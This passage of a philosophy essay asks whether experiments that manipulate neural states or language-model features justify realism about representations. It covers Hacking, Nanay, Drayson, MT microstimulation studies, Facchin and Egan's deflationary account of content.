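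Hacking can rely on a causal theory of how words refer and stay neutral about electrons, because the theory is not about electrons. This is riskier for someone who wants to stay neutral about representation, because the causal theory is already a view about what connects a sign to the thing it stands for. Her reason for accepting it for words would have to be one that does not also favour a causal theory of what features represent.

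### The objection that belief needs a description

Alan Musgrave thinks the position is incoherent. He imagines telling someone that he believes in hobgoblins. The other person takes him to mean little people who come into houses at night to do the housework. Musgrave replies that he has no beliefs about what hobgoblins do or what they are like, and that he just believes in them. He concludes that someone who says this believes nothing.

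The example works against a belief with no content at all, but Hacking's belief in electrons has content. As Sankey points out, Hacking says that we know an enormous amount about how electrons behave. He withholds belief from any particular theory of their nature.

Resnik and Stathis Psillos take the objection further. Drayson quotes Resnik's claim that we can know about theoretical entities only if we assume that the theories describing them are at least approximately true. Psillos argues that we accept an entity and the approximate truth of its description by the same process, so the two "stand or fall together." To use electrons, an experimenter has to know what they will do, and she learns that from a description of them.

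Hacking would answer that home truths describe the entity well enough. Psillos and Margaret Morrison object that there is no principled difference between a home truth and a piece of theory. Spin is an awkward example for Hacking because PEGGY II depended on the spins of its electrons, and it is hard to say what an electron's spin is without some quantum mechanics.

So the objection is right that we can't accept electrons without some description of them, but it doesn't follow that we have to accept everything physicists say about them. An entity realist can concede the need for some description if she has a way to separate the claims she believes from those she doesn't.

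### Properties that an intervention can reveal

Following Anjan Chakravartty, Matthias Egg distinguishes detectable properties from auxiliary ones. Detectable properties are causal properties, such as charge, that instruments can pick up. Auxiliary properties are attributed to the entity only by a theoretical model. According to Egg, we may believe in the detectable ones.

His test for whether a property is detectable comes from James Woodward's account of causation. We must have a well-defined notion of what it would mean to modify the property, so that we can say what difference we should then expect to observe. The modification doesn't have to be possible in practice. For instance, we cannot alter the moon's gravitational pull, but we know that the tides would change if the moon had a different mass or were at a different distance.

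Khalili explains how Egg applies this to the neutrino. In radioactive beta decay, some energy seemed to disappear. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an undetected particle was carrying it away, while Bohr suggested that energy might be conserved only on average. Both proposals fitted the data, but Pauli named a cause with a property that we can imagine changing, since a particle could carry away more or less energy, whereas Bohr revised a law without naming any cause. A property such as "being accurately described by quantum electrodynamics" also fails the test, however good the theory is, because it is unclear how anyone would modify it.

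Egg adds two more conditions. The hypothesis must be the only serious explanation of the evidence, and all of its observable consequences must be true. Egg thinks the three conditions together justify belief.

Egg's distinction may still depend partly on theory, because in the case of the tides we use Newton's theory to work out what difference to expect. Egg replies that we constantly reason about what would happen if things were different without using any formal theory, and that experimenters often do something similar. This is plausible when someone turns a dial and watches a needle, but less so for a property that we can only describe in theoretical terms.

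### Particular instances

Nanay (2019), in *Entity realism and singularist semirealism*, argues that entity realists can resist realism about theories only if they restrict their beliefs to particular cases. A physicist uses particular electrons to manipulate the charge of a particular ball, and nobody manipulates charge in general. Philosophers call the charge of that ball a property token and charge in general a property type.

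Nanay accepts singular causal claims, such as that spraying this ball on this occasion lowered its charge. He does not think we should be realists about laws, models, or the types they mention, and he regards types as useful ways of grouping tokens. An experimenter who wants to repeat the result doesn't need to believe a law, because she can look at earlier attempts and copy the successful ones in the relevant respects.

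As Khalili notes, even the singular claim uses theoretical words such as "electron" and "niobium". Nanay would reply that the claim can survive revisions to those words. Even if physicists later describe electrons quite differently, it will probably still be true that something they now call electrons hit something they now call niobium.

However, the experimenter has to know which respects are relevant. The charge of the particles is relevant and the time of day presumably isn't, but saying so already generalises about charge. Khalili makes the related criticism that a physicist who repeats an experiment seems to assume that the new electrons are of the same type as the old ones. If Nanay rejects real types, he needs real similarities between the tokens to explain why the results carry over, which is hardly simpler. Khalili recommends keeping the claim that experimenters interact only with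 particulars and leaving open whether the types are real.

### Agreement between independent methods

Markus Eronen argues that the more robust an entity or property is, the better justified scientists are in believing in it. It is robust, for a scientific community at a given time, to the extent that scientists can detect, measure, derive or produce it, or explain things with it, in a variety of independent ways.

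Hacking had made a similar argument about microscopes. If instruments that work on different physical principles all show the same structure in a cell, it would be a strange coincidence for that structure not to be real. For the neutrino, Khalili mentions detectors that record flashes from particle collisions, a tank of heavy water that gives off blue light, and chemical methods.

This helps with the objection about theory. Each detector depends on some theory, but if they depend on different theories, physicists can give up one theory without losing their reason to believe in neutrinos. The argument depends on how independent the methods are, though. If ten detectors all relied on the same doubtful assumption, the other nine would add little to the evidence from the first.

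Bas van Fraassen objected that scientists had put the same blood samples into both microscopes, so the similar outputs are unsurprising and give no evidence about unobservable structure. Khalili concludes that robustness has to be combined with a causal inference like Egg's. On his combined criterion, we may take an entity as real to the extent that only its properties explain the evidence from several independent ways of detecting it.

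He applies this test to recent cases. Dark matter fails for now, because physicists have not specified its properties well enough to say what would count as intervening on them. In 2015 the Large Hadron Collider produced data that suggested a new particle, the digamma, which would decay into two photons. That property was specific enough to look for, but the signal disappeared when physicists added the data from 2016. Gravitational waves pass, because astronomers have both inferred them from the behaviour of a pair of orbiting stars and detected them directly with interferometers. The Higgs boson passes less securely, because physicists have so far produced it only in collisions between protons.

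### What the argument would need for representations

Taken together, these replies suggest what an entity realist about representations would have to show:

1. Researchers can intervene on the representation itself, actually or hypothetically, and can say what difference a given change should make.
2. The properties by which they identify it as a representation are ones that such interventions can reveal, and not ones that only a theory of representation attributes to it.
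3. No equally good explanation of the results does without representations.
4. Several methods support the same conclusion, and they do not all depend on the same theory of representation.

Researchers who want to go beyond single interventions also need a reason to group the results. "This feature represents coffee" is a claim about a feature that is active on many tokens in many texts, so the result on one token is not enough to support it.

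As a form of manipulation, steering meets the first requirement for directions, because the multiplier $\alpha$ defines exactly what it means to change how strongly a direction is present. So by Hacking's standard, there is a good case that the directions researchers can steer with are real.

The second requirement is much harder to meet. If researchers used "representation" for whatever inside the network causes it to answer "Austin", the term would be certain to refer to something, just as "phlogiston" would if it meant only the cause of burning. But a philosopher who denies that networks represent anything could accept that such a cause exists. She would disagree only if researchers also claimed that this internal state is about Texas and can be accurate or inaccurate.

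Having such a content may also depend on facts outside the state that researchers manipulate. Similarly, anyone can pick up a hammer and use it, but it may be a hammer only because of what people made it for. Ruyant notes in *Extracting Ontological Commitments from Experimental Practice* that most accounts of artefacts make them depend on minds or language, and that this is a problem for anyone who infers from manipulation that artefacts are real in the philosopher's sense. If representation is similar, researchers could completely control a direction without having shown that it represents anything independently of how they interpret it.

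Nanay thinks that experiments on human action already justify entity realism about some mental representations, and Drayson disagrees. For features, the question is whether changing what a direction represents is well defined, as changing its strength is. Steering changes the strength, $\alpha$, and researchers normally assume that a direction labelled "Texas" still represents Texas whether they turn the strength up or down.

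## Can representations be accepted without a theory of representation?

Some philosophers think experiments have already answered this question for brains. According to Nanay, psychologists change what certain mental states represent whenever they study how people reach for things. His opponents, whom he calls neo-behaviourists, explain perception and most human action as a continuous exchange between the body and its surroundings that involves no representations. The two sides usually argue over whose theory of the mind is simpler or explains more. Nanay thinks we have good reason to accept some representations however that argument turns out.

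### Nanay's two criteria

Nanay uses "mental representation" to mean a state that attributes properties to something in the outside world. The state is wrong if that thing doesn't exist or doesn't have those properties. It doesn't have to be conscious or structured like a sentence. Nanay counts states of the primary visual cortex as representations because he thinks they can misrepresent a scene. He excludes the light-sensitive cells of the retina, which he says carry information about the scene but cannot misrepresent it.

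Following Hacking, he proposes that we accept a kind of representation if changes in what it represents directly influence behaviour. But an experimenter who sees the behaviour change can't be certain that a representation was responsible. Nanay therefore divides the proposal into two criteria:

- Criterion A: Changes in the mental state directly influence observable behaviour.
- Criterion B: Non-representational processing of the sensory input cannot straightforwardly explain those changes in behaviour.

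Criterion B reflects C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. In Nanay's version, we should not explain an action by a representation if a non-representational process will do. Snow buttercups, for example, turn to follow the sun. Changes inside the plant directly influence how it turns, so the plant meets something like Criterion A. But biologists can explain the turning without supposing that the plant represents where the sun is, so it fails Criterion B.

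### Reaching for targets, matchboxes and a cup

Nanay's main example is the motor representation, a state that represents whatever a person needs to get right in order to act. Someone who picks up a cup has to open her hand to about the right width and move it in about the right direction. If she misrepresents the cup's size or location, she is more likely to fail.

In several experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, researchers moved a target or changed its size while a person was already reaching for it. The person's movement changed midway, although people almost never noticed the change to the target. Nanay takes this to satisfy Criterion A. It doesn't satisfy Criterion B, since the visual input changed too, and a mechanism like the buttercup's might steer the hand using only the current input.

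For Criterion B he turns to a 2008 study by McIntosh and Lashley, who used two familiar British brands of matches. A Swan Vestas box is 25 per cent larger than a Scottish Bluebell box. The experimenters made an enlarged Bluebell box the size of an ordinary Swan Vestas box, and a shrunken Swan Vestas box the size of an ordinary Bluebell box. People opened their hands less for the enlarged Bluebell box than for the ordinary Swan Vestas box, and more for the shrunken Swan Vestas box than for the ordinary Bluebell box. Their grip therefore depended partly on the size they expected the brand to have. Later studies traced the effect to long familiarity with the brands rather than to learning during the experiment.

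A neo-behaviourist could reply that the colours on the box are part of the sensory input, and that years of handling matchboxes have linked certain colours to certain grips. Nanay isn't sure how this would work in detail, but he doesn't rule it out and offers a harder case instead.

If you look at a cup, close your eyes, count to ten and then pick it up, a neo-behaviourist can treat this as a delayed response to what you saw. But you can still pick it up fairly well if, before you reach, a friend tells you that she has moved it 10 cm to the left. To do this, you have to combine your memory of where the cup was relative to your body with your friend's verbal description of how it moved. Nanay sees no way to explain this without representations.

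The cup is an everyday example, not an experiment with measured errors, but few people would doubt that they could do the task. It is less clear what the example proves. According to Nanay, even committed neo-behaviourists accept that language involves representations. They could say that the friend's sentence represents a distance, while the state that guides the arm represents nothing. Nanay would presumably ask how a represented distance could combine with a state that doesn't represent any location. To answer this fair challenge, the neo-behaviourist would need a better explanation, so the argument still depends on which explanation is best.

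Nanay claims less than his title might suggest. He leaves open whether motor representations represent the object's actual properties, the goal of the action, or the movement the person might make. His argument covers only motor representations and the mental imagery that guides the arm when the eyes are shut, and he says it is compatible with the view that there are no beliefs or desires.

People have no reliable introspective access to motor representations, so Nanay infers the size that a motor representation attributes to a cup from the width of the grip. But if grip width is the only evidence of the attributed size, the claim that a change in the attributed size changes the grip could never turn out false. Testing it would require evidence about the representation that doesn't come from the behaviour being explained.

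### Neural representations in the laboratory

Neuroscientists can often get such evidence by recording from the brain. In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that neuroscientists "routinely observe and manipulate" representations. They draw a comparison with a dispute in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries over whether nerve fibres form one continuous network or belong to separate cells. Better stains and electron microscopes resolved it in favour of separate cells, and scientists could check that these methods were reliable without first settling the dispute. Thomson and Piccinini think representations, which neurologists first posited in the 1860s, have likewise become observable. Piccinini repeats this conclusion in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* and infers that representations are real.

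On their account, a representation needs both a content and a suitable role. For instance, a representation of yogurt in the fridge stands in for the yogurt and guides what its owner does about it. They explain content with a teleological theory that also uses the notion of information. A signal $S$ carries information that $p$ if it makes $p$ more probable:

$$\Pr(p \mid S) > \Pr(p)$$

A sensory state represents that $p$ if the system that produces it has the function of producing a state that carries the information that $p$ and can guide behaviour with respect to $p$. It misrepresents if $p$ is false. A motor state represents that $p$ if the system has the function of producing it to bring $p$ about.

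Their three criteria for a sensory representation have counterparts for a motor one:

| | Sensory representation | Motor representation |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the world | The signal carries information about an external state | The signal correlates with a future state of the body or its surroundings |
| Systematic mapping | Similar signals go with similar external states | Similar signals go with similar future states |
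| Effect on behaviour | The system uses the signal to guide behaviour | The signal causes movements that bring the future state about |

Neuroscientists can measure most of this without much philosophy. But the definitions rely on functions to make error possible, and none of the criteria mentions a function. An experimenter who has shown that a signal meets all three sensory criteria therefore still needs a reason to think that the system is supposed to produce it only when $p$ is true.

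### Stimulating cells that respond to motion

Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1990. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes it together with their related work on rhesus monkeys. The researchers studied the middle temporal area, or MT, a part of the visual cortex where more than 90 per cent of cells respond selectively to the direction of motion. Cells with the same preferred direction lie together in columns.

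The monkeys watched a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together in one direction, while the rest reappeared at random places. The researchers could make the direction easy or almost impossible to see by varying the share of dots that moved together. When the dots disappeared, the monkey reported one of two opposite directions by looking at one of two lights, and received a drink if it chose correctly.

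Before each test, the researchers recorded from a cluster of cells to find its preferred direction, and placed the dots in the part of the visual field that the cluster responded to. On a randomly chosen half of the trials, they passed a current of 10 microamperes through the electrode, at 200 pulses a second, for as long as the dots were visible. Earlier work suggested that such a current directly activates cells within about 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip.

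They estimated the effect with logistic regression, which in its usual form gives the probability that the monkey reports the preferred direction as

$$\Pr(\text{preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bc + ks)}}$$

Here $c$ is the percentage of dots that move together, negative if they move against the preferred direction. $s$ is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off, and $a$, $b$ and $k$ are numbers fitted to the monkey's choices. Turning on the current changes the probability exactly as adding $k/b$ to $c$ would. At one site, the current had the same effect as an extra 7.7 per cent of the dots moving in the preferred direction, and at another, an extra 20.1 per cent.

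The researchers tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it biased the monkey towards the preferred direction. The researchers had identified the preferred direction from recordings before they saw what the current did, so the result could easily have turned out otherwise. Nanay's inference from grip width to attributed size has no such safeguard.

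Other results count against simpler explanations. In one case, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank greatly or disappeared when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not cover. Newsome and colleagues also think it highly probable that the current changed a sensory signal and not a motor command, because the eye movements the monkey used to answer had no systematic relation to the direction of motion across the experiments. Drayson describes the result as an increase in eye movements towards the cells' preferred direction, which might be misread as meaning that the current simply drove the eyes.

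Recording alone could not have shown that the monkeys used the signal. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, warn that some cells may carry information that later stages of processing do not use. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond consistently to a mismatched pair of images, one for each eye, even though the viewer gets no coherent impression of depth from them. They argue that researchers have to intervene to find out whether information contributes to perception.

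Intervention can also help distinguish between two possible contents. Many MT cells respond both to direction and to binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. In *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, researchers stimulated 102 sites and examined how the effect on judgements of direction varied with the cells' sensitivity to disparity.

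*A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* uses a more informative display, in which two transparent sheets of dots move in opposite directions and look like a rotating cylinder. The direction in which the cylinder seems to turn depends on which sheet appears in front. A signal for rightward motion in front would therefore favour one rotation, while a signal for rightward motion at every depth would favour neither, because the display always contains both rightward and leftward motion. So if stimulating the cells biases the reported rotation as expected from their joint preference for direction and depth, "rightward motion at this depth" describes what they signal better than "rightward motion" does. According to Cicmil and Krug, researchers have found such a bias.

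### Drayson's objections

Drayson assumes for the sake of argument that some version of entity realism is coherent, but denies that these experiments support it for representations. She objects that Nanay's experimenters act on the environment. They move a target or swap a matchbox, watch the hand, and infer that a motor representation changed in between. Hacking's physicists sprayed the niobium ball with electrons, rather than doing something else to it and inferring that electrons best explained the change in its charge. Drayson finds no comparable manipulation of a representation in Nanay's examples.

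She accepts that stimulation in MT avoids this problem, because the researchers acted on the cells themselves. The same goes for another experiment that Thomson and Piccinini cite, in which surgeons damaged the part of the motor cortex that is active when monkeys move their arms. The more white matter they removed, the worse the monkeys became at reaching for food.

But although we know what it means to change a cell's firing rate, Drayson argues that knowing what it means to change a representation also requires knowing how the firing rate represents a direction, which takes some theory of content. In Egg's terms, the firing rate is a detectable property and its content is an auxiliary one, which the cell has only according to a theoretical model. Someone who denies that brains represent anything can accept the results at all 29 biased sites and say that the current changed the monkeys'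 choices through ordinary causes.

Drayson's last objection is about types. Calling a neural state a vehicle of representation makes a general claim, because it groups the state with others by the causal properties to which the brain's mechanisms are sensitive. This grouping lets us say that two states in different cells or at different times are the same representation. But Nanay's own version of entity realism supports only singular claims about particular causes and effects, and he denies that experiments justify realism about types. Drayson argues that, by Nanay's own standards, experiments can't show that a state is a vehicle of representation.

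She concludes that the experiments are ordinary evidence for representational theories. They make such theories more likely to be true, and so give us reason to believe in the representations these theories posit. Nanay seems to concede this when he endorses Stephen Stich's remark that much experimental data would make no sense unless we postulated something like representations. That would be a reason to believe in representations, but Nanay had hoped to avoid the debate about which theory best explains the data.

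### What Nanay could answer

Nanay's best reply to the first objection is that experimenters usually act on unobservable things by acting on something else first. Physicists, for example, spray electrons by operating a device. An experimenter still manipulates an entity if her intervention has its effect by changing that entity. If moving the target changes the reach only by changing the motor representation, then the experimenter has changed the representation, even though she only touched the target.

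This reply seems right, but it depends entirely on Criterion B. Moving the target also changes the image on the retina and everything that depends on it, so the experimenter needs a reason to think that the effect passed through a representation. With electrons, physicists can measure the charge of what comes out of the device without using the ball. Nanay has no comparable measurement of the motor representation, but Newsome and colleagues had one of the MT cells. His case would be stronger if it rested on experiments like theirs.

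Nanay could answer the objection about content by pointing out that an experimenter can know she has changed what a state represents without knowing exactly what it represents. If a cup turns out to be larger than it seemed, its actual size, the goal of the action and the movement required all change together, so the content of the motor representation changes on any of the accounts he leaves open. This defends his neutrality among accounts of motor representation, but it doesn't help against a neo-behaviourist, who denies that the state has any content to change.

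The results for depth offer a stronger answer, because they suggest that neuroscientists can narrow down a state's content by experiment without starting from a complete theory. They do need to assume that content depends at least partly on what the rest of the brain does with the state. Rosa Cao, whom Drayson cites, holds that a neural state can serve as a representation to the extent that changes in the vehicle match the changes in content that behaviour reflects. The ratio $k/b$ measures roughly this kind of match, since it expresses the effect of a current in terms of moving dots. But an informational theorist could reject the assumption that use matters, and say that an MT cell represented depth if it reliably carried information about depth, even if the animal never used that information. The assumption is therefore part of a theory, though a much smaller part than Drayson's objection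 might suggest.

The objection about types is the hardest for Nanay to answer. He could claim only that this state, on this occasion, represented rightward motion. But no single trial in the MT experiment shows that the current did anything, because the monkey might have made the same choice without it. The effect appears only when the researchers compare many stimulated trials with many unstimulated ones. They therefore have to treat the stimulated states as alike before they have evidence for a claim about any one of them. Nanay might say that the states need only resemble each other in the relevant respects, but to specify those respects he would have to generalise about the cells, much as the physicist in his other example generalises about charge.

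### The same brain by a stricter definition

If neuroscientists could simply observe representations, philosophers who looked at the same recordings should mostly agree about which states are representations. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Marco Facchin looks at some of the same parts of the brain as Thomson and Piccinini, but he looks for structural representations, which work like maps, and finds none. Some philosophers think that only structural representations could let content itself have effects in the brain, because the shape of the vehicle partly determines what it represents.

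Facchin takes his definition from Paweł Gładziejewski. A structural representation has to resemble its target in structure, and the resemblance has to guide action. It must be able to do so when the target is not affecting the vehicle, as a map of Tokyo can help someone plan a trip from Buenos Aires. The system must also be able to detect errors, for instance because its actions fail. To resemble the target, each relevant part $v$ of the vehicle must correspond to one part $t$ of the target, and a relation $R$ between parts of the vehicle must match a relation $R^*$ between parts of the target:

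$$v_a \, R \, v_b \;\rightarrow\; t_a \, R^* \, t_b$$

On a map, for example, if one dot is to the left of another, the first town is west of the second.

Facchin doubts that the layout of even the brain's best-known maps guides action. In the area that receives touch signals, for example, neighbouring patches of cortex mostly correspond to neighbouring parts of the body. He argues that if someone moved the cells around but kept all their connections and responses the same, the animal would behave just as before.

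He also cites a 2016 experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues gave rats a set of infrared sensors and connected these to the touch area. Some connections followed the layout of the body map and others didn't. All the rats eventually became good at telling infrared lights apart, but those whose connections followed the layout learned faster. Facchin doesn't think faster learning is enough, since the resemblance should still matter once the rats have learned the task. This is debatable, because a map is often most useful to someone who doesn't yet know the way.

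His other argument is that cells rarely correspond to just one thing. An MT cell is sensitive to the position, size, speed and disparity of a stimulus as well as its direction. As young animals develop, their control of movement improves, but more sites in their motor cortex come to control more than one limb. If the cortex were a map in Facchin's sense, it would seem to get less accurate as the animal got better at using it. He accepts that a map can contain some errors, but thinks that here they are the norm.

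Facchin's conclusion applies only to structural representations, so a cell that works as a simple detector might still represent something in another sense. He disagrees with Thomson and Piccinini mainly about how to define representation, rather than about the recordings. They require a systematic mapping between signals and external states, while he requires a one-to-one correspondence whose structure guides action. Recordings can't show which definition is correct, which supports Drayson's view that scientists infer representations instead of observing them.

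### Whether "can misrepresent" is already theory

A defender of neutrality might try to avoid such definitions by requiring only that a representation can be wrong. Nanay treats this as part of what "representation" means. Since all the main theories try to allow for error, the requirement resembles Hacking's home truths about electrons.

But the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent becomes less neutral when applied to an actual cell. Nanay says that the retina's light-sensitive cells can't misrepresent. Yet one of these cells occasionally responds in complete darkness just as it would to light. This could be an error, or a harmless fluctuation in a cell whose responses can't be right or wrong. By Thomson and Piccinini's criteria, it looks like an error, because the cell carries information about light, similar responses go with similar amounts of light, and the animal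 uses the signal to guide its behaviour. Nanay must have some further reason to exclude the cell, and that reason would be part of a theory of representation.

The same question arises in MT. Suppose that the current is on, most of the dots move to the left, and the monkey reports rightward motion. We would naturally say that the stimulated cells misrepresent the dots. Thomson and Piccinini can say so because, in their view, the cells have the function of signalling rightward motion. A use-based theorist can say so because the rest of the brain responds as it normally does to rightward motion. But on the crude theory that a state represents whatever activates it, the cells do not misrepresent anything, since an electric current is one of the things that activate them. The researchers know that the monkey's answer is wrong because they know which way the dots are moving. To conclude that the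 cells also misrepresent the dots, they need a view about what the cells are supposed to signal.

So for brains, the neutrality claim holds for the meaning of "represents" and partly for the evidence. A neuroscientist can say that certain MT cells represent rightward motion without choosing between teleological and use-based theories, and most informational theorists would agree with her. But she has to deny that structural representations, as Facchin defines them, are the only kind. She also has to reject neo-behaviourism about these cells, on the grounds that representations explain the results better. She still needs that argument if she manipulates the cells, though manipulation gives her much better evidence for it.

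A neuroscientist loses even this limited neutrality when the theories disagree. Cicmil and Krug describe information that neurons represent but that later processing may ignore. An informational theorist can accept this description of the cells that respond to mismatched images, but on a use-based theory, a signal that nothing uses doesn't represent anything. So a neuroscientist who says that those cells represent depth has taken a side between the theories, even if she didn't mean to.

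## Deflationary accounts of content

Deflationists about content deny that any relation between a cell and the world settles what the cell represents. Informational and use-based theorists both assume that some relation does, and disagree only about which one. Deflationists think researchers assign content to a state partly because doing so serves their purposes. On this view, once researchers know what a state responds to and what it does, there is no further fact about what it really represents.

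Deflationism about content goes further than a minimal reading of a representation claim. A researcher who reads "F represents coffee" minimally leaves open whether some substantial relation makes it true, while a deflationist holds that none does. Deflationism about truth is a separate view, since someone can hold it and still think that content consists in a substantial relation.

### Egan's account

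Frances Egan has developed the best-known account of this kind. Egan, in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, sums up her 2025 book in three claims:

1. Treating a state as a representation does not presuppose a special, substantive relation between the state and what it is about.
2. A state does not have its content essentially. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
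3. People always attribute content for some practical purpose.

The claims concern only content. Egan is a realist about vehicles, which she thinks are as real as genes. She rejects fictionalism, the view that representations are useful fictions, because a fictional object could not cause anything in the brain.

Egan's simplest example, from *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, is a machine that adds. Describing it takes two mappings. The realization function, $f_R$, picks out the physical states that matter to how the machine works and groups them into vehicles. For instance, it might group all voltages within a certain range into one vehicle. The interpretation function, $f_I$, assigns a number to each vehicle.

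Suppose that physical states $p_1$ and $p_2$ realise the vehicles $s_1$ and $s_2$, and that together they cause the machine to go into state $p_3$, which realises $s_3$. If $f_I(s_1) = 2$ and $f_I(s_2) = 3$, then $f_I(s_3)$ has to be 5. One correct sum is not enough, since a machine that always ended up in $s_3$ would get this one right too. The machine computes addition only if, for every pair of inputs and the output they cause,

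$$f_I(s_3) = f_I(s_1) + f_I(s_2)$$

Egan uses the term "mathematical content" for the numbers that $f_I$ assigns. She sees little point in asking whether such a system really represents those numbers, because the assignment only has to capture the system's causal organisation, and other assignments would capture it equally well. If we doubled every number, for example, the inputs would be 4 and 6, the output would be 10, and the equation would still hold.

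Orlandi (2026), in a review titled *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, doubts that what Egan describes should be called "content". Egan compares it to measurement, where we assign the number seven to an object's mass without supposing that the mass represents the number. Orlandi replies that this leaves only a mathematical description that fits the system. The reply seems right, but it doesn't affect the dispute about coffee, because coffee is not a number.

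Neuroscientists have to discover which function a group of cells computes, whereas interpretability researchers already know every operation the network performs. They also have the encoder's formula for calculating a feature's strength. But that formula includes nothing about coffee, so to say that a feature represents coffee, researchers need a more familiar kind of content.

### Content as a gloss

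Egan calls this familiar sort "cognitive content", and her main example comes from David Marr's theory of vision. According to Marr, an early stage of vision computes how fast light intensity changes from point to point in an image. In normal surroundings, sharp changes usually occur at the edges of objects. Theorists therefore say that the resulting state represents an edge.

Egan thinks we can explain the animal's success without saying that its states represent edges. Her "theory proper" covers the function the system computes, the steps that compute it, the structures that carry out those steps, and the normal correlation between those structures' states and things in the environment. Together these facts explain why computing rates of change helps the animal to see. The word "edge" belongs to a gloss, an informal characterisation that connects the calculation with seeing, the ability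 the theorist wanted to explain. The gloss also lets the theorist sort the system's states into accurate and mistaken ones. According to Egan, states have accuracy conditions only relative to such a gloss.

Egan illustrates how purposes help to settle content by returning to the frog that snaps at flies. A theorist who studies the frog's place in its environment may say that the frog's state represents a fly. One who wants to explain how catching prey keeps the frog alive may prefer "food", and one who wants to explain how the mechanism works may prefer "small dark moving thing". All three are present when the frog catches a fly, and Egan thinks that only the theorist's aims can settle which one to use.

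Theorists can't assign just any content that suits their aims. We could not interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones index, she says, unless they tracked the stock market. Theorists must also be able to explain how the system uses the state to do whatever they are trying to explain.

Suppose that the coffee feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about coffee and sometimes on words like "coffin", and that strengthening it makes the model write about coffee. One laboratory wants to know how the model answers questions about drinks, and another wants to know how the early layers pick out the tokens that activate the feature. On Egan's account, the first could say that the feature represents coffee, and the second that it represents words beginning with "coff". "F represents coffee" would be true relative to the first laboratory's gloss because the feature tracks coffee well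 enough, the model uses it in writing about coffee, and the description suits the laboratory's question. A laboratory that said the feature represents Texas would be wrong whatever its aims, but the first two could both be right, although they would disagree about whether the feature misfires on "coffin".

### Objections from realists

Orlandi finds the argument from the frog unpersuasive. Even if we can't say exactly what an animal's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends on our interests. The content might be slightly vague, or philosophers might not have found the right theory yet.

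Egan's second claim has a similar problem. Suppose the auditory system computes the same function over sounds that Marr's edge detector computes over light. Egan would say that the same kind of state has different contents in the two systems. Orlandi replies that this assumes the states are of the same kind, which is the point in dispute, and that what matters is what each state is designed to represent in its own system. For example, the same sort of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge.

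These objections show that indeterminacy alone does not establish Egan's view. Her better argument is that the theory proper already explains the animal's success, so a content relation would explain nothing further. Realists dispute this too. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues that content is a genuine explanatory posit in some parts of cognitive neuroscience. For language models, Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* describes a paper in which Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that the models' representations do not get their content solely from outside interpreters and social conventions. If Millière and Coelho Mollo are right, the two laboratories' aims may explain why they describe the coffee feature differently, but cannot make both descriptions correct.

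Orlandi's appeal to design is harder to apply to the coffee feature. An engineer makes a tyre gauge to measure pressure, but nobody set out to make a coffee feature, so the appeal works only if training can give a feature a purpose.

### Can vehicles be real if content is a gloss?

Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, part of a symposium on the book, that Egan can't treat vehicles and content so differently. Vehicles are hard to find in the brain. Mace notes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that neuroscientists loosely call many things vehicles, including neurons, spikes and chemical processes. According to Mace and Roskies, to find a vehicle, experimenters look for a signal that correlates with some variable, such as a feature of the stimulus, and provisionally take the signal to represent that variable. The experimenters then revise their choices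 of signal and variable together. For instance, they may decide that the timing of a cell's firing matters rather than its rate, or that the vehicle is a population of cells rather than a single cell.

Mace and Roskies argue that if experimenters need content to find the vehicles, Egan can't place content outside the theory and keep the vehicles inside it. They accept that a finished theory might describe everything in purely causal terms, but think that an account of the science should cover how scientists develop that theory. They expect Egan's position to collapse into either pragmatism about vehicles as well as content, or realism about both.

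Egan answers in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that an experimental variable is not a content. The relation between a vehicle and the variable it responds to is objective, usually causal, and part of the theory proper. She and realists disagree about whether such relations are enough to fix content or whether the theorist's aims must also play a role. She also accepts that a provisional content can guide the search for a vehicle. A vision scientist may suppose that certain cells represent edges, then revise that description after investigating them. In Egan's view, this doesn't make the content an essential property of the cells.

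Her reply answers the main objection. An experimenter can record that a cell fires more when a cue appears without saying that the cell represents the cue, and a helpful guess need not be part of the theory it leads to. But Mace and Roskies could still argue that experimenters choose which variables to test. If a different choice would have led them to divide the brain into different vehicles, the vehicles may depend on the experimenters' interests too.

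This is less of a worry with SAEs, because researchers find the directions first and label them afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues did the reverse, starting from stories about each emotion. Egan could treat the topic of the stories as an experimental variable. That reply is harder for her to make when researchers group several features into a single item based on their related labels, since the labels then help determine what counts as the vehicle.

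*Author's Reply to Frances Egan* argues that the function in Marr's theory is an idealisation that ignores random variation in the brain, so even if the model is approximately true, we can't be realists about the computational vehicles it describes. SAEs also idealise, since they only approximate the activations they reconstruct, and this is a reason to be cautious about treating an SAE's dictionary as a list of the network's real parts. But when steering with one direction has a specific, repeatable effect, that effect is a reason to treat the direction as real, in addition to how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

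### Cao on what representations are for

Mace and Roskies class the philosopher Rosa Cao as a pragmatist about both vehicles and content. In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) asks what we want the notion of representation to do in a given context. She distinguishes four things the word can refer to: a person's thoughts and experiences, neural activity that varies with something of interest, anything that plays a certain functional role, and a scheme that maps contents onto physical configurations. In a discussion in The Transmitter (2025), she says that people may go on using the word for things that have little to do with mental representations, but she objects to equivocating and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't."

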